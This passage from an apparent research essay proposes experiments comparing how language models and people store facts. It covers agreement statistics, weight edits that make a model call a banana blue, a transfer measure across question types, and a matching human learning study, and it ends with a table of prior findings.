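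When Geirhos and colleagues tested image recognition on silhouettes of objects, kappa averaged 0.67 between two networks and 0.48 between two people. One pair of networks reached 0.79 in their experiments. The networks shared no stored records, although they had learned from the same collection of images. The researchers conclude that similar mistakes are necessary but not sufficient evidence that two systems use the same strategy.

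Three checks would make the colour test more informative. The researchers could group objects by how common they are in text and calculate kappa within each group. In the invented example, kappa would fall to 0 among the 80 obscure objects. They could compare one model's naming with another model's checking to measure how much agreement comes from difficulty alone. They could also ask the same naming question in two wordings to see how much agreement to expect when only the wording changes.

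The objects also need to be hard enough. If a model named 99% of the colours correctly, it would make only six mistakes, too few for a useful comparison. Current models would probably do at least that well on common fruit, so the test would need rarer objects.

### Changing the colour of a banana

Even a carefully controlled kappa is only a correlation. To find out whether the questions depend on the same record, researchers would need to change the record. They could search for a small change to a model's weights that makes it answer "blue" to "Think of a banana. What colour is it?" The search would use several wordings of this open question and no other kind of question. The researchers would then ask:

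- Open questions in new wordings, such as "What colour would you paint it?"
- Yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it blue?" and "Is it yellow?"
- Reversed questions, such as "Which fruits are yellow?"
- Inferential questions, such as "Is it the same colour as a lemon?"

Mentioning the banana before the question helps because most language models process text from left to right, so the activations at "banana" are the same whatever question follows. If the search is limited to weights that act mainly at that word, the change can't depend on the form of the question, although later layers may still use its result differently.

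These are the colours that the answers should imply under three hypotheses:

| What the search has changed | Open | Yes-or-no | Reversed | Inferential | Open questions about lemons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record that serves every question | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue | Yellow |
| A record that serves only open questions | Blue | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow, unless the model first names the colour to itself | Yellow |
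| A general route from records to open answers | Blue | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Probably wrong |

If a model has several interchangeable records, changing one may have no effect, but changing all of them should alter every kind of answer.

The yes-or-no questions are the most useful. A model with one record might still fail the reversed questions because it can't search its records by colour, or fail the inferential questions because it retrieves the new colour too late to use it. To measure how far the change carries over, researchers could repeat the experiment with 100 objects and calculate

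transfer = objects whose yes-or-no answers change / objects whose open answers change

If 90 objects change on open questions in new wordings, and 81 of those also change on yes-or-no questions, the transfer is 0.9.

High transfer would be strong evidence for a shared record, provided that lemons stay yellow and the model doesn't start answering "yes" to "blue" for everything. Low transfer would be weaker evidence for separate records, because an edit can override a fact for one question without replacing the record behind it. The researchers should therefore repeat the search in a fresh copy of the model, using only yes-or-no questions. If each search changed only its own kind of answer for most objects, a single shared record would be much harder to defend.

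### The matching experiment with people

The human version has to rely on learning, because nobody can rewrite one fact in a person's brain. Participants could spend a week learning the colours of 40 invented fruits, practising open and yes-or-no questions equally often. The researchers would then change the colours of half the fruits. One group would learn the new colours only from open questions and the other only from yes-or-no questions, both with feedback. The next day, everyone would answer all four kinds of question, first under time pressure and then without it.

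If people use one record, those who practised naming the new colour should also reject the old one in a yes-or-no question. If they use separate records, they should often still accept the old one, at least when they must answer quickly. With more time, they could recall the new colour and compare it with the one in the question, which would hide the difference.

To compare a model with people directly, researchers should train it on the same invented fruits, update it with the same two kinds of practice and give it the same instructions. The facts must not be in its prompt, and in the timed part of the test it should answer without writing out any reasoning. Salehjahromi and colleagues propose judging memory changes in brains and models by the same standards, including whether a change survives rewording, lasts over time and leaves other knowledge intact.

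Neither the people nor the model would be learning in quite the usual way, since a week's practice with an invented fruit differs greatly from a lifetime of eating bananas. But the experiment would provide the human baseline that most tests of the single-store assumption lack. If people's new knowledge also carried over only partly from one kind of question to another, the same result in a model would not show that it stores facts differently from people.

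Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence comes from studies that test different senses of "the same knowledge". The last column shows whether each group of studies points towards or away from a similarity between models and people:

| What researchers tested | Sense of "the same knowledge" | Type of evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Claude checks a banana's colour | Process | Interventions on activations | Away from retrieving a colour and comparing it |
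| How models look up facts and respond to edits | Organisation | Interventions on activations and weights | Mixed, because results depend on how researchers add the new fact |
| Whether answers agree across directions, tasks, wordings and languages | Organisation | Answers, with some interventions | Away in early models, closer to people in newer ones |
| Whether swapping France for China changes many answers | Organisation | Interventions on activations | Towards one representation for many questions, with exceptions |
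| Whether models have a general signal of truth | Organisation | Probes, with some interventions | Mixed, with a shared signal for simple facts that changes with the task |
| What models learn about colour and the senses | Content | Answers, with some activations | Towards for colour, weaker for movement and some senses |
| Whether models recall and forget as people do | Process | Answers | Mostly away, with some similar mistakes |
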